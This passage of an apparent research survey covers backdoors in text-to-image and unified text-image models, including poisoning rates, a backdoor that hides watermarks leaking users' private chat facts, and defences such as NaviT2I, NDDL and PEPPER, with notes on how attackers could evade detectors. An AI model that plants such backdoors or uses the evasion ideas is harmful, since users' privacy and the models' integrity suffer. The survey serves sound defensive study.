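| What the model learns to follow with the text | LIQUID, data only | Janus-Pro, data only | LIQUID, training | Janus-Pro, training |
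|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger word | 14.8% (0%) | 22.7% (0%) | 9.8% (0%) | 5.4% (0%) |
| Arbitrary pictures | 36.2% (11.0%) | 58.8% (13.3%) | 10.2% (4.0%) | 42.1% (20.9%) |
| Pictures with the flag | 48.4% (0%) | 90.3% (0%) | 57.8% (0%) | 35.0% (0%) |

The direct connection between the trigger word and the text works poorly because the model was trained to write the text straight after the word. In use, it has to generate a whole picture first, and the word's influence weakens over that distance. A flag in the generated picture comes just before the text, which matches the order in training.

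Arbitrary pictures avoid the problem of distance but give the model no signal for when to write the text, so the attack also affects clean prompts and is easier to notice. In one case, where the attacker controlled Janus-Pro's training, this cruder version had a higher ASR than the full attack, but its false triggering rate was 20.9%.

The link does not form in every model. On Anole, which can also produce text and images in one sequence, an attacker who controlled training got the flag into 16.2% of pictures and the text into 16.4% of responses, but both appeared together in only 2.8%. If the two were independent, they would appear together in 2.7% of cases, so the picture apparently did not prompt the text.

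### Poisoning rate and length of training

Braun and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate and the number of training steps for "freedom" on LIQUID. Each step uses one example, so the poisoning rate times the number of steps is roughly the number of times the model trained on a poisoned example.

| Poisoned share | Training steps | Poisoned examples in training | ASR, picture and text | False triggering rate |
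|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 37.2% | 0% |
| 1% | 20,000 | 200 | 44.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 50,000 | 500 | 57.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 61.9% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 49.2% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 72.3% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 86.4% | 5.7% |

The ASR mostly follows the number of poisoned examples in training, counting repeats. The three runs with 500 poisoned examples had fairly similar ASRs, although their poisoning rates differed by a factor of ten. The false triggering rate rises with the poisoning rate. If the victim trains for long enough, a backdoor can therefore be both effective and hard to notice at a low poisoning rate. These are single runs on one model, and none involved pretraining.

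### Watermarks that reveal an earlier conversation

Some unified models generate text autoregressively but use diffusion for pictures. In *The Poisoned Conversation*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) backdoored two such models, OmniGen2 and BAGEL, to leak private information. If a user mentions a sensitive fact in a chat, such as a pregnancy, and later asks for an unrelated picture, the picture contains an invisible watermark. An attacker who finds the picture online can detect the watermark and learn that the user mentioned the fact, even if the model ran only on the user's own computer.

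The attacker first trains a small network to turn a 48-bit message into a faint change $\delta$ to an image's latent, and another to read the message back. The attacker then trains adapters that make the generator target $z+\delta$ instead of the clean latent $z$ when the chat contains the trigger. Both generators use the straight-line flow described earlier, so the velocity they learn changes from $\epsilon-z$ to $\epsilon-z-\delta$. This training loss applies only to the less noisy half of the path, whereas FlowHijack succeeded by changing the noisiest part, plausibly because a watermark is fine detail, unlike a robot's course.

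In OmniGen2, the adapters change only the diffusion transformer that generates the images. This is a second case, alongside the ten-image attack on FLUX.1, of training a text-triggered backdoor into such a transformer, and it shows that an adapter can be enough to implant one.

Braun and colleagues tested 13 sensitive facts with phrasings the models had not seen in training. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures, the attacker detected every mention of depression on OmniGen2, but only 59% to 80% of mentions of pregnancy. The average over all facts and both models was 70%. Compressing, resizing or blurring the pictures usually made little difference. Many detections would still be wrong when the fact is rare. If 100 of 10,000 pictures came from chats about depression, the attacker would correctly flag up to 100 pictures and wrongly flag 99.

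Commercial-style text scanners for malicious prompts did not help, because the trigger, "I am pregnant", is an ordinary sentence. Simple classifiers trained to spot the watermark from image statistics had AUROCs between 46% and 79%. Braun and colleagues advise users to start a new chat before generating images, which removes the trigger from the model's context.

### Which defences apply?

Braun and colleagues tested one defence against ToBAC that changes the training. The developer trains the model on each image-text pair in both directions, sometimes generating the picture from the text and sometimes the text from the picture. The model then has to predict both the harmless-looking caption with the trigger and the attacker's text from a poisoned picture, and these two targets conflict. On LIQUID, the joint ASR fell from 57.2% to 2.4% for "freedom", from 48.4% to 0% for "proud" and from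 28.3% to 7.8% for "smart". The FID rose by 0.9 to 1.5.

This defence breaks the link between picture and text, but the trigger can still produce the unwanted picture. It also requires control over training, so it cannot help someone who downloads an already poisoned model.

Four prompt scanners were of little use. One, a gibberish detector, flagged 70% of prompts with Greek letters and none of the 100 clean prompts, but only 4% to 6% of prompts with ordinary trigger words. The other three flagged almost nothing.

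Many detectors for diffusion models cannot run on generators that predict tokens. Elijah and TERD reconstruct a trigger in the starting noise, which LIQUID and Janus-Pro do not have. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) looks for unusual changes along the denoising path, and NaviT2I, from *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025), looks for unusual neuron activity in the early denoising steps. Both need a denoising process, which LIQUID and Janus-Pro also lack. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) changes the strength of cross-attention, but LIQUID has no separate cross-attention. A defender could examine token probabilities or self-attention instead, but would need a new detector with its own thresholds.

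*BlackMirror* (2026) is a better candidate because it compares the prompt with the finished image and needs no access to the intermediate steps. It might detect a rainbow flag that is not in the prompt, whichever kind of model generated the image. Braun and colleagues mention this type of check as an option but did not test it on an autoregressive generator.

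## How do the defences developed on U-Net models work, and what in them depends on the U-Net?

Every defence relies on measuring something that a backdoor tends to change, such as the attention maps, the noise predictions or the variety of the generated images. Researchers mostly found these changes in early versions of Stable Diffusion. A defence carries over to a transformer only if the transformer has the same feature and a trigger still changes it in the same way. Researchers can check the first condition from the architecture, but they need an experiment to check the second.

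### T2IShield and similar attention maps

In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced what they describe as the first detector of triggered prompts for text-to-image diffusion models. It uses the U-Net's cross-attention maps, which normally differ from word to word. When a prompt contains a trigger, the other words' maps take on the shape of the trigger's map. Wang and colleagues call this assimilation, and suggest that the trigger has to suppress the other words to force its own content into the picture.

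The simpler of their two tests averages each token's map $M^{(i)}$ over the 50 denoising steps and measures how far the $L$ maps lie from their common mean $\bar M$:

$$F=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert.$$

In a toy picture with two positions and a prompt with three tokens, $F$ is 0.38 if the maps are (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), and 0.05 if they are (0.8, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.75, 0.25). The detector flags a prompt when $F$ falls below a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at 2.5 for real maps. The second test applies a linear classifier, trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, to the covariance of the maps, which captures more of their structure.

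The second test had an average F1 score of 88.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with triggers and targets that the classifier had not seen. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that the detector catches). The simple test reached 86.5%, but its precision was 92.5% against *Rickrolling the Artist* and only 66.1% against VillanDiffusion. If each evaluation used equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, the simple test wrongly flagged about 8% of clean prompts for *Rickrolling the Artist* and 49% for VillanDiffusion. The threshold was the same, so the clean maps of the two kinds of backdoored model must differ. A threshold can therefore fail on another model with the same architecture.

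The second test also depends on the attacks used to train it. After training on VillanDiffusion alone, it caught 67.6% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts, compared with about 86% after training on both attacks.

The defender needs access to the model's internals. The check takes a few hundredths of a second at most, compared with 14 seconds to generate a picture in the same timing test. After an alarm, T2IShield searches for the trigger by cutting the prompt in half and generating a picture from each half. It keeps the half whose picture resembles the original picture and repeats this until one token remains. If neither picture resembles the original, it treats the alarm as false. This search took about 39 seconds per prompt and had an F1 score of 86.4%.

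PixArt-α still has cross-attention maps, so the test could run on it after recalibration. In Stable Diffusion 3, joint attention also mixes the text tokens with one another, so their maps might be similar even on clean prompts, which would weaken the signal. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses how the maps change between denoising steps, so it also depends on cross-attention.

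### UFID and pictures that stay alike

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) needs no access to the model's internals. It appends unrelated phrases, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", to a prompt and generates a picture from each version. A clean model should draw something different each time, but if the prompt contains a trigger that forces a fixed picture, that picture should keep appearing. For models without prompts, UFID adds a little random noise to the input instead.

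An image encoder turns the $n$ pictures into vectors, and the suspicion score is

$$D=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

The score is half the average similarity between pairs of pictures. If all six pairs among four pictures have a similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.45. If the similarity is 0.5, the score is 0.25. The defender chooses the threshold using a small set of validation samples.

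Guan and colleagues support the method with a theorem about how perturbation separates clean from triggered outputs. The theorem assumes that clean outputs vary more than triggered ones, so it cannot show that this holds for a particular attack.

On models without prompts, the AUROC was between 96% and 100%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it ranged from 94% to 96% for VillanDiffusion, from 87% to 91% for Rickrolling and from 81% to 82% for the personalisation attack. The method needs more computation because it uses four or more pictures instead of one. On tiny pictures, the time per sample rose from 0.82 to 2.10 seconds.

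No part of this method is specific to the U-Net, so a defender could run it on FLUX.1 or LIQUID by changing only the threshold. Its main weakness is its reliance on assumptions about the attacker's target.

### When the trigger does not dominate the picture

T2IShield and UFID both rely on the trigger controlling the whole picture. When it does, the other words in the prompt lose their influence, their attention maps become alike, and appended phrases don't change the picture. T2IShield's search for the trigger relies on this too, because the half of the prompt that contains the trigger must still produce roughly the same picture.

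When a backdoor turns a dog into a zebra, the model still follows most of the prompt. If "Iron Man" is appended to the prompt, the model may draw a zebra beside Iron Man, and if "Kitchen Dish Washer" is appended, it may draw a zebra in a kitchen. These pictures vary about as much as pictures of a dog would. A backdoor that adds a patch in a corner of the image changes even less, and the words outside the trigger keep their own attention maps.

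In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested both detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using backdoors with different kinds of target. The table gives the AUROCs, and those for T2IShield are for its covariance version.

| Attack | What the trigger changes | T2IShield | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Whole picture | 85.9% | 98.0% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 51.4% | 45.2% |
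| BadT2I, sentence | Patch | 57.8% | 60.3% |
| EvilEdit | Dog to zebra | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Personalisation | Dog to a particular toy | 68.7% | 71.4% |

Neither detector did better than chance against the invisible character or EvilEdit. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID works less well when triggered pictures are as diverse as clean ones, as with BadT2I. They suggest also checking how well the picture matches the prompt. *BlackMirror* bases its detector entirely on that comparison, which does not require the trigger to dominate.

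Backdoors that change style are an intermediate case. A watercolour backdoor changes the look of the whole picture but not its subject, so the pictures share a style but differ in content. Guan and colleagues report an AUROC of 87% for the version of Rickrolling that changes an attribute such as style.

Even a backdoor that replaces the entire prompt can produce dissimilar pictures. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that Rickrolling still succeeded on 72% to 98% of short prompts with UFID in place, depending on the trigger and on which model judged the pictures. The paper attributes this to attacks that alter only part of a picture, but that does not fit Rickrolling's whole-prompt attack. A more likely explanation is that Rickrolling's target is a description, which the generator can draw in many ways, while VillanDiffusion's target is one fixed image.

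An attacker who knows about these detectors can choose a target that helps evade them, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues did with SemBD's scenes of several objects. Guan and colleagues tried a cruder evasion, in which the attacker mixes clean pictures into the target set. UFID became less effective, but the backdoor also stopped working. The model they tested took no prompts and the backdoor had a single target image, so any variety in the outputs made the attack less successful. When the target is "any zebra", the outputs can vary without the attack failing.

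### Signs in the denoising steps

Some newer detectors do not compare words or finished pictures. They look at how the backdoor acts during generation.

Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in *STEDiff* that backdoor attacks on text-to-image models are redundant in space and time, so an attacker can plant a backdoor with much less training. Their attack, STEBA, was up to 15 times as fast and needed 82% less GPU memory. Their detector, STEDF, models two traces of this redundancy, an "enrichment" in the weights and an uneven effect across the denoising steps. In the best case, it detected 99.8% of backdoors. A diffusion transformer also has weights and denoising steps, but its layers are different, so a defender would have to find out again what a backdoor's traces look like.

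Wang, Gu and colleagues use a signal that is easier to collect. They compare the noise predictions $\hat\epsilon$ from neighbouring denoising steps:

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t=\mathrm{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}).$$

This difference stays within a regular range on clean prompts but jumps at certain steps when a trigger steers the picture towards the attacker's target. The detector measures the difference's mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step on 500 clean prompts, then flags any prompt whose difference exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at even one step. The factor $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 to 6. It is smaller at early steps, where ordinary variation is large, and larger at later steps, where a tight limit would cause false alarms. For example, if the clean mean at an early step is 0.020, the standard deviation is 0.004 and the factor is 2.5, the limit is 0.030, so the detector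 flags a prompt whose difference reaches 0.035.

Wang and colleagues call this access "gray-box". An auditor does not need the weights, but the company that runs the model has to cooperate by providing the noise predictions and some clean prompts.

The average AUROC over the five attacks in the table was 90.8%, compared with 84.4% for NaviT2I, the next best detector. It was 96.7% for the invisible character, where T2IShield and UFID had failed, but only 80.4% for EvilEdit. The EvilEdit score may be low partly because the attack itself often failed. Its ASR in the same paper was 46.8%, so most prompts with the trigger did not produce a zebra. If those prompts leave no trace in the noise predictions, even a perfect detector would reach an accuracy of only about 73% on an equal mix of clean and triggered prompts, close to the 74.4% that Wang and colleagues measured.

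The detector became much less accurate when the user's guidance setting differed from the one used to compute the clean statistics, so an auditor needs separate statistics for each setting. Changing the sampler or the number of steps had little effect.

This defence checks only the noisier 60% of the denoising process. To see whether an attacker could exploit this, Wang and colleagues trained BadT2I only on the remaining steps, and its attack success rate was zero. They conclude that a backdoor cannot work in the late steps because those steps only refine details. This conclusion is too general, because Braun and colleagues trained their invisible watermark, which is a fine detail, only on the less noisy half of the process, most of which the defence does not check.

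On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which predicts velocities, Wang and colleagues had to change the signal to how far the noisy latent moves between steps. In the simplest sampler, this movement is the predicted velocity multiplied by the length of the step. The new signal therefore reflects the size of a prediction, while the old one reflected the change between two predictions. The AUROC was 83.0% for BadT2I's invisible character and 92.1% for its sentence trigger. The test included no other attack.

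For that test, Wang and colleagues adapted BadT2I to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and trained a separate backdoored copy. Because BadT2I trains the denoiser, this is apparently another text-triggered backdoor inside a diffusion transformer, alongside the cases on FLUX.1 and OmniGen2. They do not report its attack success rate.

### Changing the prompt

A defender can also try to break the trigger by altering the prompt before the model processes it. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, replace look-alike letters with Latin ones, swap words for synonyms, translate some words ("white cat" becomes "white gato") and introduce small spelling mistakes. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, these changes lowered the ASR from 100% to 0% for Rickrolling and for a personalisation attack. VillanDiffusion's ASR fell from about 100% to 28% with one trigger and 30% with the other.

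The result for Rickrolling is unsurprising, because a table of look-alike letters removes a Cyrillic "o" every time. That step needs almost no computation and works in front of any generator, although it would damage prompts written in Russian or Greek. The random changes are riskier, because changing a single letter can turn "cat" into "car". When the researchers later reran the method on short prompts for EvilEdit, the FID was 85.

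Their later method, PEPPER, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt so that the words mean something different but the picture looks the same. For example, "latte coffee" might become "beige beverage". PEPPER changes the meaning because a backdoor often also affects phrases close to the trigger. With EvilEdit and the trigger "mb pen", ordinary synonyms and paraphrases left the ASR at 99% to 100%, while PEPPER reduced it to 1% or less.

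PEPPER also adds harmless details, because each word in a longer prompt gets a smaller share of the attention. Chew and colleagues found that, without any defence, EvilEdit succeeded on all short prompts but on at most 5% of long ones. Its low ASR on long prompts with PEPPER therefore doesn't show that PEPPER works, and the short prompts are a better test. The table shows the ASR on Stable Diffusion, as judged by CLIP.

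| Attack and trigger | No defence | T2IShield | UFID | PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, U+0B20 | 100% | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Rickrolling, U+0585 | 100% | 71% | 86% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 100% | 99% | 58% | 10% |
| Personalisation, "beautiful car" | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
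| Personalisation, "[V]" | 100% | 93% | 82% | 1% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 27% | 99% | 32% |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100% | 51% | 97% | 1% |

PEPPER failed completely on "latte coffee", the phrase Chew and colleagues use to illustrate how it works. One of their actual rewrites was "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage", which still describes a latte.

The figures in the UFID column are uncertain because they depend on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, UFID's ASR was 0% for "beautiful car" and 11% for "beautiful cat". Chew and colleagues found that both judges agreed with people about 99% of the time, but they checked this on pictures made with PEPPER from long prompts, where agreement was easy because the attack had rarely succeeded. Their claim that UFID and PEPPER together stop every attack on short prompts also depends on the judge. The combined ASR was zero throughout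 with GPT-4o, but 30% for "beautiful cat" with CLIP.

Altering the prompt should work well against IBA, since changing a word breaks the sentence pattern it relies on. *Trigger without Trace*, the paper on IBA, says that perturbation works against earlier attacks. SemBD could be harder to stop, because PEPPER is designed to preserve the scene that serves as SemBD's trigger.

These methods rewrite the prompt, so they do not depend on the U-Net and can be applied to any prompt-based generator. Chew and colleagues leave tests on diffusion transformers, flow-matching models and autoregressive generators to future work.

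### Reconstructing a trigger in the noise

Elijah and TERD both reconstruct a trigger in the starting noise from the shift it causes in the model's output. Elijah uses the reconstructed trigger to test whether a model has a backdoor, then retrains the model to remove the shift. TERD can also check individual inputs for the trigger.

Both need the model's weights, but TERD scored 100% on precision, recall and AUROC against BadDiffusion and TrojDiff in tests by Guan and colleagues on two image datasets. UFID's precision in the same tests was 90% to 97%.

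These methods depend more on the noising formula than on the U-Net, so adapting them to a rectified-flow transformer would mainly require new formulas. The larger limitation is that they cannot reconstruct a trigger that is a word in the prompt, because the word does not change the starting noise.

### Removing the backdoor from the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning is the simplest way to try to remove a backdoor, but clean training data hardly ever contain the trigger, so they rarely correct the model's response to it. The backdoor weakens only if training happens to change something it depends on. In Zhang and colleagues' test, this apparently happened for EvilEdit but not for Rickrolling.

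If the defender knows the trigger, concept editing is more direct. T2IShield passes the trigger it has found to one of two existing editing methods, which make the model treat the trigger like an empty prompt. ReFACT edits the text encoder, and UCE edits the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on 16 triggers. ReFACT lowered the average ASR from 97% to 1%. UCE lowered the average to 20% but had no effect on three triggers: "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko". UCE also damaged the pictures, which were hardly more similar to clean ones than before the edit.

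ReFACT looked much less reliable in *Backdoor Sentinel*. The table shows the ASR on Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after backdoor removal with several methods, including Backdoor Sentinel's own.

| Attack | Before | ReFACT | UCE | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0% |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 74.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 37.3% | 0.6% | 4% |
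| Personalisation | 92.9% | 81.7% | 91.4% | 2% |

ReFACT erased the single invisible character but not the longer triggers. UCE removed three of the four backdoors but made images from clean prompts much worse, raising their FID from 39 to 129 in one case and from 36 to 112 in another. For EvilEdit, erasing the trigger "beautiful dog" also removes what the model needs to draw a beautiful dog.

Wang, Gu and colleagues describe two unlearning methods that also require the defender to know the trigger. Spatial attention unlearning, by Jha, Aravindan and colleagues (2025), compares the attention patterns of clean and triggered prompts and removes the trigger's effect on them. The distillation method in *Sealing the Backdoor* (2025), by Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, uses the backdoored model as its own teacher, so the defender doesn't need a separate clean model. The teacher gets the prompt without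 the trigger, and the student gets the prompt with the trigger and is trained to match the teacher's noise predictions and cross-attention maps.

Wang and colleagues object that unlearning a trigger can also destroy the ordinary concept. The objection applies to erasing "dog", but less clearly to distillation, where the teacher model still supplies the right picture. Distillation has a different problem if the trigger is the plain word "dog", as in TWIST, because removing the trigger also removes the animal from the prompt.

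Backdoor Sentinel can repair a model without knowing the exact trigger. A language model expands one flagged prompt into 100 longer versions that keep the original wording, so the trigger stays in every one. A reference model then generates a correct picture for each version. Training uses one loss to move the backdoored model towards these reference pictures and another to separate its predictions for them from its predictions for the backdoored pictures. Both losses apply only at the denoising steps where the detector found a jump. The repair took about three minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

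For the sentence trigger, 50 training updates on selected denoising steps removed the backdoor, while 50 updates spread over all steps left an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.8%. With 200 updates over all steps, the ASR fell to 0.3%, but the images got worse.

Wang and colleagues report that the repair neutralises 98.5% of triggered prompts on average. That figure includes EvilEdit's prompts, more than half of which had failed to activate the backdoor even before the repair. They also report only a mild loss of quality. The average FID on clean prompts stayed at about 42, but a drop from 55 to 35 for the personalisation attack offset rises of 4 to 8 points for three other attacks. Each flagged prompt reveals only one trigger, so a model with several backdoors would need several repairs.

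On SDXL, the same repair reduced the ASR to between 0% and 5.5%. Wang and colleagues did not try it on Stable Diffusion 3. Its losses compare model predictions, which could be velocities, so the method does not appear to need a U-Net. ReFACT could edit the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 one by one. UCE would face the same obstacle there as EvilEdit.

### What each defence needs

In the table, "DiT" means a transformer with cross-attention, such as PixArt-α, and the autoregressive column covers models like LIQUID. "Yes" means that the quantity exists, but the defence may still not work.

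| Defence | What it uses | DiT | MM-DiT | Autoregressive model | Models in its own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Cross-attention maps | Yes | Only as part of joint attention | No, only self-attention | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| UFID | Several output pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes | DDPM, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| STEDF | Weights and denoising steps | Yes, with different layers | Yes, with different layers | Weights only | Text-to-image diffusion models |
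| Textual perturbation | Prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| PEPPER | Prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stable Diffusion |
| Elijah | Noise predictions from marked noise | Yes | Velocities instead | No | Diffusion models without prompts |
| TERD | Noise predictions from marked noise | Yes | Velocities instead | No | Diffusion models without prompts |
| Backdoor Sentinel, detection | Noise predictions from neighbouring steps | Yes | Movement of the latent instead | No | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 3 Medium, SDXL |
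| Backdoor Sentinel, repair | Noise predictions and a reference model's pictures | Yes | Velocities instead | No | Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL |
| Spatial attention unlearning | Attention patterns, known trigger | Yes | Only as part of joint attention | No, only self-attention | Text-to-image diffusion models |
| Distillation-based unlearning | Noise predictions and cross-attention maps, known trigger | Yes | Velocities and part of joint attention | No, token probabilities instead | Text-to-image diffusion models |
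| Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights and clean training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No single paper; Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the tests above |

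## Which defences have been tested on diffusion transformers, and how well did they do?

Backdoor Sentinel is the only defence in the table above whose own paper tests it on a text-to-image transformer, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, as described earlier. Two other detectors, NaviT2I and NDDL, have results on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and NDDL also has results on PixArt-α. All of these experiments tested the detection of triggered prompts, and none tested methods for removing a backdoor from a transformer.

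### NaviT2I masks one word at a time

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a detector in *NaviDet* and later renamed it NaviT2I. Shengfang Zhai had also led the work on BadT2I, one of the attacks it is meant to detect. The later version of the paper, *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, starts from the observation that, in backdoored copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing the trigger from a prompt changes the denoiser's activity more than removing an ordinary word does. The difference is already visible in the first denoising steps.

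NaviT2I skips very common words such as "a" and "on", because a backdoor that responded to them could not stay hidden. It replaces each remaining token in turn with a padding token, which carries no meaning. It then runs the denoiser for one step on the full prompt and on each masked version, starting from the same noise. For each masked version, it computes the average absolute difference from the full prompt's activations in each layer and adds these differences up over the layers. In convolutional layers, it first averages the activations over the whole image, but a transformer has hardly any such layers.

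Some words matter more to a picture than others, even in a clean model. NaviT2I corrects for this by dividing the change in activations, $\delta$, by the change in the output of the text encoder, $T$:

$$V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\lVert T(c)-T(c_k)\rVert},\qquad S=\frac{\max_k V_k}{\mathrm{mean}(V')}.$$

Here $c$ is the full prompt and $c_k$ is the prompt without token $k$. The set $V'$ contains only the ratios below the 75th percentile, so that an outlier does not raise the average it is compared with. A high score $S$ means that one word affects the denoiser far more than its meaning would suggest.

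Take the prompt "A dog sleeping on a green bench", with a Cyrillic "o" in "dog" as the trigger. The numbers are invented.

| Masked word | Change in activations | Change in text vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| "sleeping" | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| "green" | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| "bench" | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |

The 75th percentile is 5.25, so the average covers the three lower ratios and comes to 2.5. The score is 12 / 2.5 = 4.8. With ordinary letters, "dog" might have a ratio of 3.5, and the score would be only 1.4.

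To set the threshold, the defender computes the scores of some clean prompts and adds 1.2 standard deviations to their mean. If clean scores average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 2.1. This requires no knowledge of the attack, but it flags a fair number of clean prompts by mistake, about 12% if their scores are normally distributed.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, NaviT2I had an average AUROC of 96.3% over eight attacks, compared with 78.0% for the better version of T2IShield and 69.3% for UFID. It scored 97% or higher on every attack except BadT2I's sentence trigger (89.7%) and EvilEdit (85.5%). For EvilEdit and the personalisation attack, Zhai and colleagues kept only triggered prompts that produced the target, so failed attacks did not lower the detector's score.

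### NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion 3.5

Zhai and colleagues tested their defence, NaviT2I, on a transformer by applying the attack from *Rickrolling the Artist* to Stable Diffusion 3.5. NaviT2I's AUROC was 99.9% when the trigger replaced the whole prompt and 82.8% when it changed the style. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, both figures were above 99%.

UFID, which compares pictures from several versions of a prompt, was close to chance at 48.3% and 54.5%. Zhai and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 reacts strongly to small changes in the prompt, so the pictures differ even when a trigger is present. They did not test T2IShield because they thought it depended on a U-Net's attention maps.

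The detector's AUROC of 99.9% for whole-prompt targets implies that some threshold would separate clean and triggered prompts almost perfectly. But its accuracy with the automatic threshold was 88.7%, so that threshold was in the wrong place, probably too low, and would need adjusting before use. If half of the test prompts were clean and the detector caught every triggered one, it wrongly flagged about 23% of the clean prompts. At that rate, a service where one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger would get about 226 false alarms for every correct one. Accuracy for the style target was lower, at 74.3%.

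In this test the backdoor was in the text encoding, and the transformer's own weights were clean. NaviT2I can therefore detect a backdoor's effect in the transformer's activations when the text vectors it receives have been altered. This is useful, but a user can also remove this kind of backdoor by reinstalling the encoders. The test did not measure how well NaviT2I would work against a backdoor trained into the transformer.

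Placing the backdoor in the text encoder may even have made detection harder. If NaviT2I measures the change in text vectors with the backdoored encoder, masking the trigger also makes that change large, and dividing by it removes part of the signal. When the backdoor is in the denoiser, the text vectors change only as much as the trigger's ordinary meaning warrants, so the ratio keeps the full effect. NaviT2I's AUROC of 97.0% for BadT2I's invisible-character trigger on Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows that it can detect such backdoors in a U-Net.

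### NDDL learns how generation normally proceeds

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) argues that a detector built around one sign of a backdoor will miss attacks that don't show that sign. Its defence, Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), therefore trains a small network on clean prompts to predict how generation normally proceeds from step to step, and flags prompts for which the prediction fails.

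At each step, NDDL summarises three things the model produces:

- For the attention maps, it records how concentrated they are, how complex their structure is, how much attention each token gets, and how much the attention heads differ from one another.
- For the latent, it records the size of each channel, its energy at low, middle and high frequencies, the change since the previous step, and how much that change itself has changed.
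- The summary of the noise prediction is similar, but records the variance within each channel in place of the last of these.

Together these numbers form a vector $r_t$ of length $d$. The network $G$ takes this vector and the timestep and predicts the change to the next vector. The prediction error is

$$E_t=\frac1d\,\lVert r_{t+1}-r_t-G(r_t,t)\rVert^2.$$

NDDL averages the error over short windows, five steps long in the experiments on timing, and takes the highest window average as the suspicion score. Suppose the error is normally 0.01 but rises to 0.09 for five of 50 steps. The average over the whole process is 0.018, less than twice the normal value, while the affected window averages 0.09. The defender sets the threshold from clean prompts, as with NaviT2I.

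The paper also gives a bound on when this should work. Let $\eta$ be the largest error the network makes on normal transitions, and let the backdoor shift a transition by $\lVert\delta\rVert$. The error is then at most $\eta$ for a clean prompt and at least $\lVert\delta\rVert-\eta$ for a triggered one, so the triggered error is certain to be larger only if $\lVert\delta\rVert > 2\eta$. Detection may still work for smaller shifts, but this isn't guaranteed.

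Each of the three kinds of summary is weak on its own. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a BadT2I backdoor, attention alone gave an AUROC of 62.3%, the latent alone 59.5% and the noise prediction alone 62.9%. Attention and the latent together gave 88.8%, and all three gave 99.2%. Across five attacks on that model, NDDL's AUROC ranged from 97.0% to 99.2%.

### NDDL on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α

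NDDL's developers then applied the attack from *Rickrolling the Artist* to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and reported a similar test on PixArt-α. Exact trigger recovery is the share of triggered prompts in which the method correctly identifies every trigger token.

| Model | Detector | Accuracy | AUROC | Exact trigger recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | NDDL | 91.2% | 92.7% | 87.5% |
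| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | NaviT2I | 83.8% | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | UFID | 42.2% | 40.1% | – |
| PixArt-α | NDDL | 92.3% | 91.7% | 87.1% |
| PixArt-α | NaviT2I | 85.5% | 87.0% | 78.2% |
| PixArt-α | UFID | 52.5% | 50.6% | – |

NDDL did best on both models. If these tests used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts, as the paper describes for each attack, the choice of prompts could shift an AUROC by only one or two percentage points, which is too little to explain NDDL's lead over NaviT2I. The lead may still depend on the particular backdoored model, the target, or how carefully NDDL's developers set up NaviT2I, which reached 99.9% for one Rickrolling target in its own paper.

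UFID flags prompts that produce less varied images, but its AUROC of 40.1% is below chance, which means that triggered prompts tended to produce more varied images than clean ones.

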